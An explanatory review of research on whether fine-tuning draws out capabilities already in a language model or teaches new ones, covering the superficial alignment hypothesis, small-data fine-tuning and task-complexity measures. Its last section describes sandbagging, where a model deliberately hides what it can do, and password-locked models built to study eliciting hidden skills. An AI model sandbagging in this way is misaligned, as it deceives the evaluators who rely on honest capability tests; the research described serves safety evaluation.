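# Whether fine-tuning elicits latent capabilities or teaches new ones

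## What does it mean for a capability to be present before fine-tuning?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In pretraining, by far the largest stage of training, an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until it predicts the next token well across a very large collection of text. The result is a base model. Developers then fine-tune the base model by training it further on a much smaller set of data or rewards, for example so that it follows instructions or writes working code.

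Fine-tuning often succeeds after very little training, and researchers disagree about what this shows. The model may already have had the skill, which fine-tuning then elicited, or it may have lacked the skill and learned it quickly. The difference matters for safety. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains that someone with little data and computing power may be able to elicit a latent skill, whereas having to teach the model a new one is a higher and more predictable barrier.

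### Training methods and how to count their cost

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with good responses, raising the probability it assigns to those responses. Reinforcement learning doesn't need example responses. The model generates responses, a checking program or a second model gives each a reward, and training makes the high-reward responses more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the base model. Either method can update all the weights or use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes them and trains small added matrices, typically with less than 1% as many parameters as the model.

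*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) rejects the view that supervised fine-tuning only brings out existing capabilities while reinforcement learning discovers new ones. Demonstrations from a stronger model or a search procedure can contain behaviour that the base model would never have produced. Reinforcement learning under a strict penalty may only make the model's occasional successes frequent. Because the choice of method doesn't settle whether a capability is new, much of the argument is about the resources needed to obtain it.

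Acquisition cost is the amount of training needed to reach a set level of performance. Researchers measure it in examples, training steps (updates to the weights), compute (the number of arithmetic operations), trained parameters or bits of information. These measures can conflict. The answer to a four-option multiple-choice question carries at most two bits, while a worked solution to a mathematics problem can carry hundreds, so 100 examples may contain a lot of information or very little. The number of trained parameters indicates how much new information the model can store, but not how much it does store.

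*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) puts several of these measures on one scale. It measures the length, in bits, of the shortest program that can reach a given score using a model's weights. The program may contain compressed training examples, LoRA weights or a compressed prompt. For some tasks, programs as small as 151 kilobytes were enough to get strong performance from models with billions of parameters. Donoway and colleagues instead count the bits a model absorbs from its training data, and divide by the number of examples or trained parameters to compare runs. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) uses the length of a soft prompt, a string of trained vectors placed before the input while the weights stay frozen. By this measure, getting a model to repeat a single token was easy, but chess performance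 kept improving as the prompt grew to hundreds of trained tokens.

The program length, number of examples or number of training steps used to reach a given score is an upper bound on the minimum needed. Vergara-Browne and colleagues note that no algorithm can compute the shortest possible program, and a better choice of data or settings might have reached the same score with fewer examples or steps. A high measurement is therefore weaker evidence that a skill was missing than it first appears.

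### Exhibiting a capability and possessing one

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) draws a useful distinction between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability. In the paper's example, the task is to translate single words from French to English. A prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary is not, because a model that knows no French could look the words up.

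Greenblatt and colleagues' informal account depends heavily on the word "reasonable." In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) offer something closer to a test. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but it doesn't show that the model can add. If a tester replaces 23 with 24, a model that is adding will change its answer, while this one will not. If the tester rewords the question but keeps the numbers, a model that is adding will give the same answer as before. The idea extends to the dictionary prompt, where a model that merely looks words up will swap its translations if the tester swaps two of the entries.

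A harder problem with Greenblatt and colleagues' definition is that it counts only capabilities that prompts can elicit. They acknowledge that this leaves out capabilities that fine-tuning could easily elicit. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) similarly calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (intervening on the model's internal activity) can elicit it, and absent if it requires explicit training. By that definition, any skill that appears only after fine-tuning was absent before, even if the fine-tuning was slight, so the definition alone settles whether fine-tuning elicited the skill or taught it. Donoway and colleagues use "latent" more broadly, for structure that is already in the model and that fine-tuning may surface. Asking what fine-tuning does requires this broader sense, but prompting alone can then no longer determine whether a skill is latent.

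### Why a low score settles little

A model that fails on one prompt might succeed on another that nobody has tried, which is why Greenblatt and colleagues think it is difficult to show that a model lacks a capability. Donoway and colleagues also point out that a model can get exactly the same score before training whether a skill is latent or absent.

Arithmetic in rare scripts is a clear example. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) rewrote the digits of 336 arithmetic problems in 20 other scripts, including Khmer and Thai. The accuracy of four large models from 2024 and 2025 fell by roughly 66 to 87% on average. Naming the script in the prompt did not noticeably improve accuracy. Writing the operator word in a language that uses the script helped substantially, and providing a table that matched the digits to ordinary ones helped most. A tester who had stopped after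 naming the script would have concluded that the models lacked the skill. Yet for some scripts, the models already knew what was in the table. When asked only to convert Khmer or Thai numerals into ordinary digits, all four got every number right.

A model can also fail a task because it responds to a different one. In *Semantic Deception*, De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) wrote addition problems in invented symbols and put the key in the prompt. In one problem, the symbols were words chosen so that 34825 + 6071 = became "what is the capital of France , answer in one word". OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, sometimes answered sentences like this and ignored the sum. The older GPT-4o consistently recognised that it had to add. It would be odd to conclude that o1 could not add. On Harding and Sharadin's account, a model has a capability if, under some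 set of conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at the task, so an answer about France is no evidence either way.

All-or-nothing marking hides still more, because it gives a near miss the same zero as nonsense. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small open models 16,991 multiplications in ordinary digits and had them answer without working. The models got between 25% and 61% right. But when one of them, Qwen3.5-2B, was wrong, it missed by only 1.1% on average.

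### What a model can produce within a budget

Whether a model gives the correct answer any probability at all is far too easy a test of capability. The last step of a language model's computation assigns some probability to practically every sequence of tokens, so every model would count as capable of nearly everything. Harding and Sharadin illustrate this with an imaginary model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each token at random. It could in principle produce any proof or poem, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its chance of producing a particular ten-token answer is one in 10^50.

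Li and Liu therefore define a model's "accessible support" as the set of behaviours it can practically produce under finite budgets for sampling, search, optimisation and movement away from the base model. Fine-tuning that makes behaviours within this set more reliable is elicitation. If fine-tuning enlarges the set, they call it capability creation, which others call teaching.

Their algebra shows why the starting probability matters so much. Take reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength β for departing from the base model. The ideal end point gives a response y to a prompt x the probability

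q(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β)

where p₀ is the base model's probability and R the reward. Training multiplies what is already there. If one response starts out a thousand times rarer than its rival, it overtakes the rival only when its reward is higher by more than β ln 1000, or about 6.9β. If p₀ is zero, no reward helps. And if p₀ is merely minute, the response never turns up among the samples and so never earns its reward.

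Li and Liu distinguish two kinds of behaviour that are difficult but not impossible to reach. Tail behaviours are rare in a single attempt but appear across many. Barrier behaviours require a series of unlikely intermediate steps that ordinary sampling seldom completes.

There is no single way to estimate accessible support. The estimate depends on the base model, the sampling method, the scoring and the compute allowed, and researchers use different thresholds. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, treat a problem as beyond a model if its chance of success per attempt is below about 0.023, the 95% upper limit on that chance after 128 failed attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) allows 256 attempts and calls a problem out of reach only if the chance of at least one success is 40% or less, which is equivalent to about 0.002 or less per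 attempt.

Whether a capability counts as present can depend on how many attempts the model gets. Wang and colleagues give the example of a problem with five steps, each of which the model gets right with probability 0.3. It solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024, and they class this as something the model cannot do. But over 256 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 46%, so under a rule that allows that many attempts, the solution is rare but recoverable. Both thresholds are defensible, so a claim that a skill was "already in the base model" is incomplete unless it states how many attempts were allowed.

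### Four cases

A plain choice between elicitation and teaching is too coarse for most of the experiments. Four cases do better:

- Present but not shown. The model can do the whole task within a modest budget, but ordinary prompts do not bring it out.
- Parts present but not combined. The model can do each component and almost never chains them together.
- Absent but quick to learn. The model lacks something that the task requires, and a little training supplies it.
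- Absent and slow to learn. The missing piece takes a great deal of training, or a different kind of training.

Suppose a tester gives a base model three-digit multiplications in symbols other than ordinary digits, and it scores zero.

A model may have a skill but not show it under a particular prompt. For example, given a suitable prompt, a model might convert Khmer numerals and multiply them. Given a tester's prompt, the same model might instead continue the line with more exercises, as a textbook page would. Fine-tuning then only has to make one existing behaviour more likely than another, and a handful of examples may be enough. Researchers can create this case on purpose by training a model to show a skill only when the prompt contains a password.

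The model may instead convert the numerals reliably and multiply ordinary digits reliably, yet almost never convert, multiply and convert back in a single attempt. The rare-script results look most like this, although the success of the digit table makes them close to a case where the model only needs the right prompt. The five-step example indicates how training on the individual steps alone could help. If training raises the success rate of each step from 0.3 to 0.7, the success rate of the whole task rises from 0.0024 to about 0.17, provided that the steps fail independently. Wang and colleagues call the result a new capability, even though they describe the training as amplifying single steps, which someone who looked only at the steps would call elicitation.

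Now suppose the symbols were invented yesterday. The model multiplies well but cannot tell which symbol means 7, and a prompt that included the key would be a dictionary prompt. Ten symbols can be matched to ten digits in about 3.6 million ways, so the key holds just under 22 bits, and a few worked examples could pin it down. Fine-tuning might take no more training than it did for the Khmer numerals, yet the model certainly lacked what it learned. This is a problem for the view that needing little training proves a skill was already there. One can fairly reply that multiplication was there and only the notation was new, but then the verdict depends on whether the skill in question is "multiplying" or "multiplying in this notation".

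Finally, the model may be unable to multiply three-digit numbers in any notation. Gemma-4-E2B comes close to this when it has to answer directly. It got 2.6% of such products right in tests by Bolton and colleagues. Training must then teach the model to form partial products and add them, and more examples of the usual kind may not be enough. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) attributes the failure of standard fine-tuning on multi-digit multiplication to a local optimum, a solution that small adjustments cannot improve. This solution lacks the links between distant digits that the task needs. The model learned to multiply when the researchers added the running sum as a second training target. How quickly a model learns a skill therefore depends partly on the training method, and a better method can speed up learning without any change in the base model.

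Forecasters care whether a capability is present before fine-tuning because they measure how much fine-tuning small open models need to acquire a skill, then extrapolate to larger models. If the small models had to learn a skill that the large model already has, the extrapolation may badly overstate how much fine-tuning the large model needs.

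## What is the superficial alignment hypothesis, and how well has it held up?

The superficial alignment hypothesis is the best-known attempt to explain why so little fine-tuning can be enough. "Alignment" here means turning a base model into a helpful assistant. Under this hypothesis, a language model gets almost all its knowledge and skills from pretraining, and later training mainly selects a style or format. The hypothesis has held up well for tone, layout and ordinary question answering. For mathematics, the evidence supports the weaker claim that a pretrained model can reach a good score after very little fine-tuning. Its score often keeps rising with more, and some of the improvement goes beyond style.

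### The hypothesis and its first test

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, proposed that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. Pretraining data includes recipes, exam papers and forum arguments, and a base model can continue a text in the style of any of them. On this view, fine-tuning gets it to write consistently in the style of a helpful assistant. If that is all fine-tuning does, a small set of examples should be enough, and Zhou and colleagues tested this prediction.

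"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, Meta's 65-billion-parameter base model, on 1,000 prompts with good responses, about 750,000 tokens in all, and used no reinforcement learning. Of these examples, 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, and 50 came from an existing collection of language tasks. The researchers wrote the other 200 themselves in a uniform assistant's tone. Crowd workers then compared the new model, LIMA, with five other systems on 300 prompts, using answers those systems gave in April 2023. They rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46%, Bard's in 58%, and that of OpenAI's older DaVinci003 in 65%. LIMA also tended to beat Alpaca 65B, the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

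Two smaller results give more direct evidence of where the skill came from. None of the 1,000 examples was a conversation, yet the model could hold one to some extent, with excellent replies in 45.2% of turns. Adding 30 sample dialogues raised that figure to 76.1% and reduced failures from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on increasingly large sets of Stack Exchange answers. A 16-fold increase in data did not improve ChatGPT's ratings of the model's responses, but filtering the data for quality did.

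A small set of examples should be enough whether fine-tuning only selects a style or the model learns new things quickly, so the result doesn't show which is happening. The test would also have been poor at detecting a missing skill in, say, arithmetic. The prompts were largely open-ended requests for things like advice, recipes or stories, and people's preferences among such answers depend a good deal on tone and layout.

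### Getting the same effect from a prompt

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) used prompting instead of fine-tuning in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. If a prompt alone can turn a base model into a good assistant, the model did not need to learn that skill through changes to its weights.

The researchers first measured how often a fine-tuned chat model and its base model disagree. The chat model answered 1,000 queries, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, the researchers gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how it ranked the chat model's token. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The larger disagreements were mostly over words such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot", which set the tone, organise the answer or introduce a refusal. Disagreement was greatest near the start of an answer.

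These figures make the two models look more alike than they are when each writes alone. The base model always continued text that the chat model had written, and an opening such as "Thank you for asking! The" already makes a helpful answer likely. Without such an opening, a base model may repeat the question or make up more questions. Counting tokens also gives a token in a greeting the same weight as a digit that determines whether the answer to a sum is right.

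Lin and colleagues then tried to get good answers from base models with a fixed prompt, a method they call URIAL. The 1,011-token prompt comes before every query and contains a description of how an assistant should behave and three sample exchanges. These are about renewable energy, a detective's interrogation, and how to torture a friend who stole money, to which the sample answer suggests alternatives. OpenAI's models rated the answers to 1,000 test instructions on a scale from 1 to 5. With the prompt, the base model Mistral-7B averaged 4.63, against 4.44 for the version its developers had fine-tuned. The base Llama-2-70B averaged 4.74 with the prompt and 3.33 with a bare template, against 4.67 for its fine-tuned counterpart. The weaker Llama-2-7B scored slightly below its fine-tuned counterpart, at 4.33 against 4.47.

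The three exchanges contain almost nothing about the test questions, so URIAL meets Greenblatt and colleagues' standard for a "reasonable" prompt, which is that it does not itself supply the capability. This is good evidence that the base models already had the skill of general question answering. But open models remained weak at coding and mathematics with or without URIAL, and Lin and colleagues thought fine-tuning might still be necessary for those skills.

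### Small datasets for competition mathematics

In early 2025, two teams reported that small datasets were enough for mathematics as well. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) selected 817 problems from tens of millions, paired them with carefully chosen worked solutions, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition with 30 problems, rose from 16.5% to 57.1%. When they instead fine-tuned the same model on 100,000 solutions from a standard collection, its accuracy fell to 6.5%.

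Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, used 1,000 questions with reasoning generated by a Google model. The same starting model went from 26.7% to 50.0% on the AIME after 26 minutes of training on 16 GPUs. It reached 56.7% when the researchers made it reason for longer by inserting the word "Wait" where it tried to stop. (The teams' starting scores probably differ because one averaged 16 sampled answers to each problem and the other took a single answer.)

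Both teams suggest that the ability to reason was already in the model. Ye and colleagues argue that the number of examples needed depends on how complete the model's knowledge is and how well the examples demonstrate using that knowledge, not on how hard the task is. Muennighoff and colleagues hypothesize that fine-tuning "just activates" an ability from pretraining. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a later account of the same experiment, goes further and treats the result as having revealed a latent capability.

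Some details favour this reading. Only 53.6% of the solutions in the s1 training set were correct. A model that improves this much on material that is nearly half wrong has probably learned a way of working, such as writing out more steps and checking them, more than it has learned mathematics. Ye and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on their 817 examples. This model has the same architecture and size as the newer one but weaker pretraining data, especially in mathematics and code, and it reached only 10.0% on the AIME. Pretraining clearly matters a great deal, but the comparison doesn't show whether the newer model already had the reasoning skill or had the mathematical knowledge to learn it quickly.

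A more basic difficulty is that the developers of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had already fine-tuned it, so we can't tell from either experiment whether the latent skill, if there was one, came from pretraining or from that earlier fine-tuning. The 817 examples also contain more information than one might expect from so few. They are long worked solutions, many from much stronger reasoning models, and Li and Liu point out that such demonstrations can contain behaviour the learner would never have produced.

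It is also unclear how much fine-tuning on a small dataset can improve a model. When Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned on their full pool of 59,000 examples, their model scored 53.3% on the AIME, solving one more problem than with 1,000 examples. But a model of the same size that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 examples scored 72.6%. Muennighoff and colleagues call it an open question whether 1,000 examples could match that.

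### Where more examples keep helping

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, made the most direct case against the hypothesis. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on between 100 examples and several thousand, and scored them on mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps to answer. In each case the score P followed a power law in the number of examples D:

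P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b is a constant that depends on the model and the task. If b were 5, for instance, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by about 1.6, whether the increase was from 100 to 1,000 or from 1,000 to 10,000. Each extra example adds less than the one before, but the curve has no plateau in the range they tested.

They also repeated the LIMA recipe on Llama-3 8B and compared it with fine-tuning on 1,000 examples from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The model scored 14.7% on the GSM8K test after training on the LIMA data and 46.5% after training on the GSM8K data. Yet when GPT-4o judged the same answers using LIMA's instructions for judges, it preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers 84.4% of the time and the other model's 0.24% of the time. This casts doubt on preference ratings as a measure of skill. Zhou and colleagues relied mainly on human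 judges, but they had found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other.

Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of mistake to find out what the extra examples were improving. Improvements in formatting levelled off after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but mistakes in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling as the training set grew. Fine-tuning therefore improved more than formatting, although it wasn't necessarily teaching the model from scratch. Further examples may make a model more reliable at steps it already gets right some of the time, which Li and Liu would count as elicitation.

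Their experiment on news is a clearer case of teaching. They collected 100 events from after March 2023, when Llama-3 8B's knowledge ends, and wrote questions that required both the new fact and something else. One question, for example, asked for the father of whichever musician had Spotify's biggest song in 2023. The base model answered 12% of these questions correctly, and 37% after fine-tuning on the events. A version that they had first fine-tuned on multi-step questions went from 27% to 55%. No one could have elicited these events from a model whose training data predated them. The result therefore rules out the hypothesis as Raghavendra and colleagues phrase it, that a model learns *all* its knowledge in pretraining. It does not rule out the version by Zhou and colleagues, who wrote "almost entirely", because a hundred facts are very little beside what pretraining supplies.

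The researcher Nathan Lambert also rejects the hypothesis but holds a view close to it. In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* (2025), he describes post-training (the stages after most of pretraining) as extracting and amplifying valuable behaviour already in the base model. He compares it to Formula 1, where a team begins the season with a new chassis and engine, then gains a lot of speed from months of work on aerodynamics. Lambert's team raised one model's average score from 35 to 48 through post-training, without changing most of its pretraining.

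Lambert objects to the word "superficial". A few thousand examples can change a model's style and improve its results on chat benchmarks, but these gains often do not carry over to harder tasks, and Lambert thinks that training on mathematics, especially with reinforcement learning, changes far more than style. Lambert accepts that developers can teach a model new skills, but considers it much more efficient to elicit existing ones, and notes that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new. The disagreement with Zhou and colleagues is therefore mainly about how much work it takes to bring skills out, rather than where they come from.

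### Changing only the output layer

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin et al., 2025) counts a change as superficial if altering the model's output layer alone can produce it. The earlier layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, h. The output layer, a matrix W, then computes Wh, which gives a score for every possible next token. Altering W therefore affects which token the model picks but not how it processes the text.

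They froze the rest of the base model and trained an addition to W, called ΔW, so that the scores (W + ΔW)h gave token probabilities as close as possible to those of the fine-tuned chat model. They trained on the chat model's outputs because new data might have taught the base model something that alignment had not. On Llama 2, the altered output layer did as well as full alignment on tests of toxic and unsafe responses. It recovered an average of 78% of the improvement on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, and 58% on GSM8K. The table gives Chen and colleagues' measurements of GSM8K accuracy for several ways of adapting the same two base models.

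| Version of Llama 2 | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 6.6% |
| Base model with the URIAL prompt | 4.9% | 17.7% |
| Fine-tuned on the LIMA data | 5.8% | 11.4% |
| Base model with altered output layer | 14.0% | 22.6% |
| Chat model | 23.0% | 32.4% |

In one of their examples, the models had to find the total cost of some pastries. The base model added up the prices and ignored the quantities. With the altered output layer, it set out the steps properly and got all three subtotals right, but added $204, $160 and $330 to make $894. The chat model gave the correct total, $694. Chen and colleagues conclude that the output layer can supply the layout of a worked solution, and that this helps a good deal, but that the calculation depends on the earlier layers.

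That may well be right, but it doesn't show that alignment taught the model to add. A base model could have a skill in its earlier layers that no change to the last layer can bring out. The missing 42% of the improvement on GSM8K is therefore a limit on what this method can elicit, not an estimate of how much the model learned.

### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne and colleagues blame much of this dispute on undefined terms. Zhou and colleagues had stated the hypothesis without defining "knowledge", "capabilities" or "subdistribution of formats", so supporters could point to small datasets, small adapters or good prompts, and critics could point to scores that kept rising. Their replacement is a single quantity, task complexity. A task T consists of a range of inputs, how likely each one is, and a rule for scoring answers. For a target performance δ, they define:

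- C(T_δ), the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ on the task. The program has to be self-contained.
- C(T_δ | θ), the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ when it can also use θ, the weights of a particular model.
- I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ), the information that the model contains about the task at that level of performance.

Suppose the task is to solve 90% of grade-school word problems. Without a model, a program would have to interpret ordinary English, plan a solution and carry it out, so it would presumably be very long. With a good model to call on, it might need only a few lines and a well-chosen prompt. The hypothesis then becomes that, for many complex tasks of practical interest, a short program is enough once it has access to a pretrained model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to decide what counts as a short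 program or a good score, so they plot program length against score and leave the threshold open.

In practice, the measured length covers only a script and any data it carries, because Python and its libraries are treated as part of the machine. Each method of adapting a model yields a different kind of program.

A program based on training data contains a compressed set of examples. It decompresses them, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the test questions. The examples are compressed using the model's own predictions, so that a token with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to store. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten. A thousand examples therefore make a much shorter program if the model assigns their tokens high probabilities.

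Other programs contain the trained weights of an adapter such as LoRA, usually at 16 bits per weight. The remaining kind leaves the model's weights unchanged and contains a compressed prompt of worked examples or, as in URIAL, examples and an explanation of the task. Prompts mostly gave the best results among the shortest programs, training examples did best at medium lengths, and adapters did best among the longest.

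Measuring everything in bits also shows that the change from fine-tuning can be larger than it seems. Other researchers had compressed the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base model to about one bit per parameter, and took this as a sign that fine-tuning adds little. For SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, that is still about 3 billion bits, while the largest training set in Vergara-Browne and colleagues' experiments takes up about 30 million bits.

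### How short the programs are

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3 and two sizes of Olmo3, all open models with public training data. Before any adaptation, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. The program contained even less information about the task than its size suggests, because the bare scripts for prompts and training examples take up 2,832 to 3,704 bits, leaving fewer than 200 bytes for the prompt or examples themselves. In English-to-French translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

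Reaching a model's best score took many more bits. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits (0.6 megabytes) on GSM8K and 25 million (3 megabytes) on IFEval, a test of following instructions such as "do not use commas". SmolLM3's score on GSM8K did not level off until the program reached about 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes).

This is the basis of their reply to Raghavendra and colleagues. Because complexity depends on the target performance, a task can have low complexity at 70% and high complexity at 80%, so fast early gains are compatible with slow later ones. The reply is good, but it defends a different hypothesis from the original. Zhou and colleagues claimed that later training mainly teaches format. The new version doesn't restrict what the program contains, so 500 bytes of hints on arithmetic would be evidence for it. Reasoning errors keep falling after the format is right,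 which is still evidence against the original version.

They respond to Chen and colleagues by adding the output-layer method to the same plot, which shows that its programs are neither short nor highly accurate. The output layer of a model this size contains over a hundred million numbers, so changing all of them requires a long program. They also see no reason to restrict the term "superficial" to knowledge that can be reached by changing one linear layer.

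Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared pretrained models with versions that had been through their developers' full post-training. SmolLM3's best score on GSM8K rose from 58.4% to 82.8%, and much shorter programs were enough for strong performance. For the post-trained models, programs longer than about 10,000 bits, or just over a kilobyte, brought little further improvement. The researchers interpret this reduction in program length as what it means for post-training to bring skills to the surface. But they acknowledge that both models' post-training data included training data for GSM8K and IFEval, which could explain part of the effect, so they also tested other tasks.

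SmolLM3's post-training used about 150 gigabytes of text. The program may be so much shorter after post-training because some of the information it needed is now in the weights, which the definition doesn't count toward program length. A short program for a post-trained model is therefore weak evidence about what the model learned in pretraining. This applies to LIMO and s1, which both started from a post-trained model.

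### Loose bounds and simple tasks

The program lengths that Vergara-Browne and colleagues report are upper bounds, so they can show that a short program is enough to reach a score, but not that a long one is necessary. These bounds can be very loose. The 6.2-gigabyte program for SmolLM3 is about the size of the model's entire set of weights because it stores a complete fine-tuned copy, but the training set that produced that copy was only about 30 million bits. A program that contained the training set and repeated the same training run should reach the same score at less than a thousandth of the length.

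A program's length also doesn't reflect how long it runs. A program can fine-tune the model for hours before it answers the first question, and those hours don't add to its length. If 1,000 bits of examples are enough to teach a model something it has never seen, task complexity is as low as if the model had known it all along. The measure therefore doesn't distinguish between the two explanations that LIMA left open, although it does give an upper bound on how much new information the model can have received from outside.

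An even more basic problem is that a short program may be enough simply because the task is simple. A program can always ignore the model, so C(T_δ | θ) can never be meaningfully larger than C(T_δ). For example, a line or two of Python can multiply three-digit numbers perfectly without a language model. A short program that gets a model to multiply them is therefore almost no evidence of what the model had learned, because I(T_δ; θ) is small however the model performs. The same is true of sorting a list or counting the letters in a word. A low C(T_δ | θ) is evidence of stored skill only when the task would be complex without the model.

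Whether GSM8K is such a task is a matter of judgement. Measuring C(T_δ) would require finding the shortest program that solves word problems without a pretrained model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues say that C(T_δ) is too difficult to estimate, so they could not calculate I(T_δ; θ) for any of their tasks. Intuition is also unreliable, because there is no limit on how long a program can train itself. For example, a program containing only the rules of chess and a procedure for playing against itself could be short and still become very strong.

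Their tests on models with random weights give a partial substitute. The best program they found starting from an untrained Olmo3-7B scored 1.1% on GSM8K, compared with 67.6% starting from the pretrained version. Word problems are therefore plausibly complex without pretraining, at least for the kinds of programs they tried. On IFEval, however, the untrained model reached 26.6%, compared with 68.5% with pretraining, presumably because even meaningless text can satisfy some instructions, such as avoiding commas.

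## What does it cost to recover a skill that was hidden on purpose?

When a model improves after a little fine-tuning, as in LIMA or s1, nobody has an independent record of what it could do beforehand. Researchers can get around this by taking a model that has a skill, training it to stop showing the skill under ordinary prompts, and measuring how much fine-tuning brings the skill back. With good demonstrations, very little fine-tuning is usually enough. However, this doesn't establish that a skill a model gains from a little fine-tuning was already there.

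### Locking a skill behind a password

Greenblatt and colleagues built their own cases because they knew of only a few natural ones where a model had a skill that prompting failed to bring out. Their main worry was sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it can, for example in a test of dangerous capabilities. *Password-locked models*, an earlier post from the safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests also studying such models to learn how well an organisation could hide what its model can do. Models with deliberately hidden skills also help researchers measure acquisition cost. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation* (2024), Krasheninnikov, a member of Greenblatt's team, points out that the skill is definitely there, so researchers know what score to aim for and can tell when elicitation has failed.

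A password-locked model learns from two sources of answers. The "strong policy" supplies the good answers it should give when the prompt contains the password, and the "weak policy" supplies the poor answers it should give otherwise. The training set is

D_lock = {(x, y) : y ~ π_weak(x)} ∪ {(pwd + x + pwd, y) : y ~ π_strong(x)}

where x is a problem, y an answer and pwd the password. Greenblatt and colleagues used the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" as the password and put it before and after the problem. In 80% of the weak examples they inserted a wrong password, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", which presumably kept the model from treating any odd sentence as the signal.

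The weak answers came from smaller models in the Pythia family. The researchers first fine-tuned these smaller models to imitate the strong policy, because otherwise the models often made no real attempt at the task. They then tried to unlock the locked models without the password, using problems kept out of the locking stage. GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations for every task except MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with an answer key. In the main experiments, the researchers did not use the strong policy's own answers, because a real tester would not know which answers the model could most easily imitate.

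| Task | Model with the hidden skill | Model it imitates when locked | Good demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | Pythia-1B | One or a few recover most of the skill |
| MATH (competition problems with written reasoning) | DeepSeek-Math 7B | Pythia-1B | Eight recover most of the skill |
| Explaining the mistake in a program | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | Pythia-1B | A few help a lot, but more never close the gap |
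| MMLU | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | A few hundred |

### What good demonstrations recover

On the tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU needed a few hundred, which Roger (2025), in *Eliciting the capabilities of scheming LLMs*, attributes to how little information each answer contains. This explanation is plausible because 256 answers at two bits each carry at most 512 bits, about what one worked solution might hold. Recovering the hidden performance may therefore take a similar number of bits on all four tasks.

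Training on a single demonstration still took hundreds of passes over it. Greenblatt and colleagues tried 256, 512 and 1,024 passes and reported whichever gave the best average score on the test problems. Choosing the number of passes this way makes the results look slightly better than a tester without those scores could expect.

Explaining the mistake in a program was the exception among the long-answer tasks. The model stayed well below its password score no matter how many of GPT-4's explanations it trained on, but came very close to that score when it trained on demonstrations from the strong policy instead. The model had the same hidden skill in both runs, so the shortfall must have come from GPT-4's demonstrations.

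Prompting did much worse than fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues tried worked examples, guesses at the password and some simple jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's training). Only prompts containing something very close to the real password raised the score. By their definition, the models had the skill throughout, since the password is a prompt that supplies no mathematics or code. But a tester who didn't know the password would have had little chance of finding it.

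Demonstrations from one domain also unlocked others. After 512 demonstrations from algebra alone, a locked model did about as well on the rest of MATH as one trained on demonstrations from the whole dataset. Training only on geometry, only on easy problems or only on hard problems gave similar results. On MMLU the results varied more by subject. For a model locked on both code and mathematics, Roger reports that mathematics demonstrations raised its mathematics score to about 30%, while code demonstrations alone raised it to about 28%. Unlocking carried over even when each domain had a different password. A few hundred programs contain very little competition mathematics, so the transfer from code to mathematics is better evidence of elicitation than a small number of demonstrations alone.

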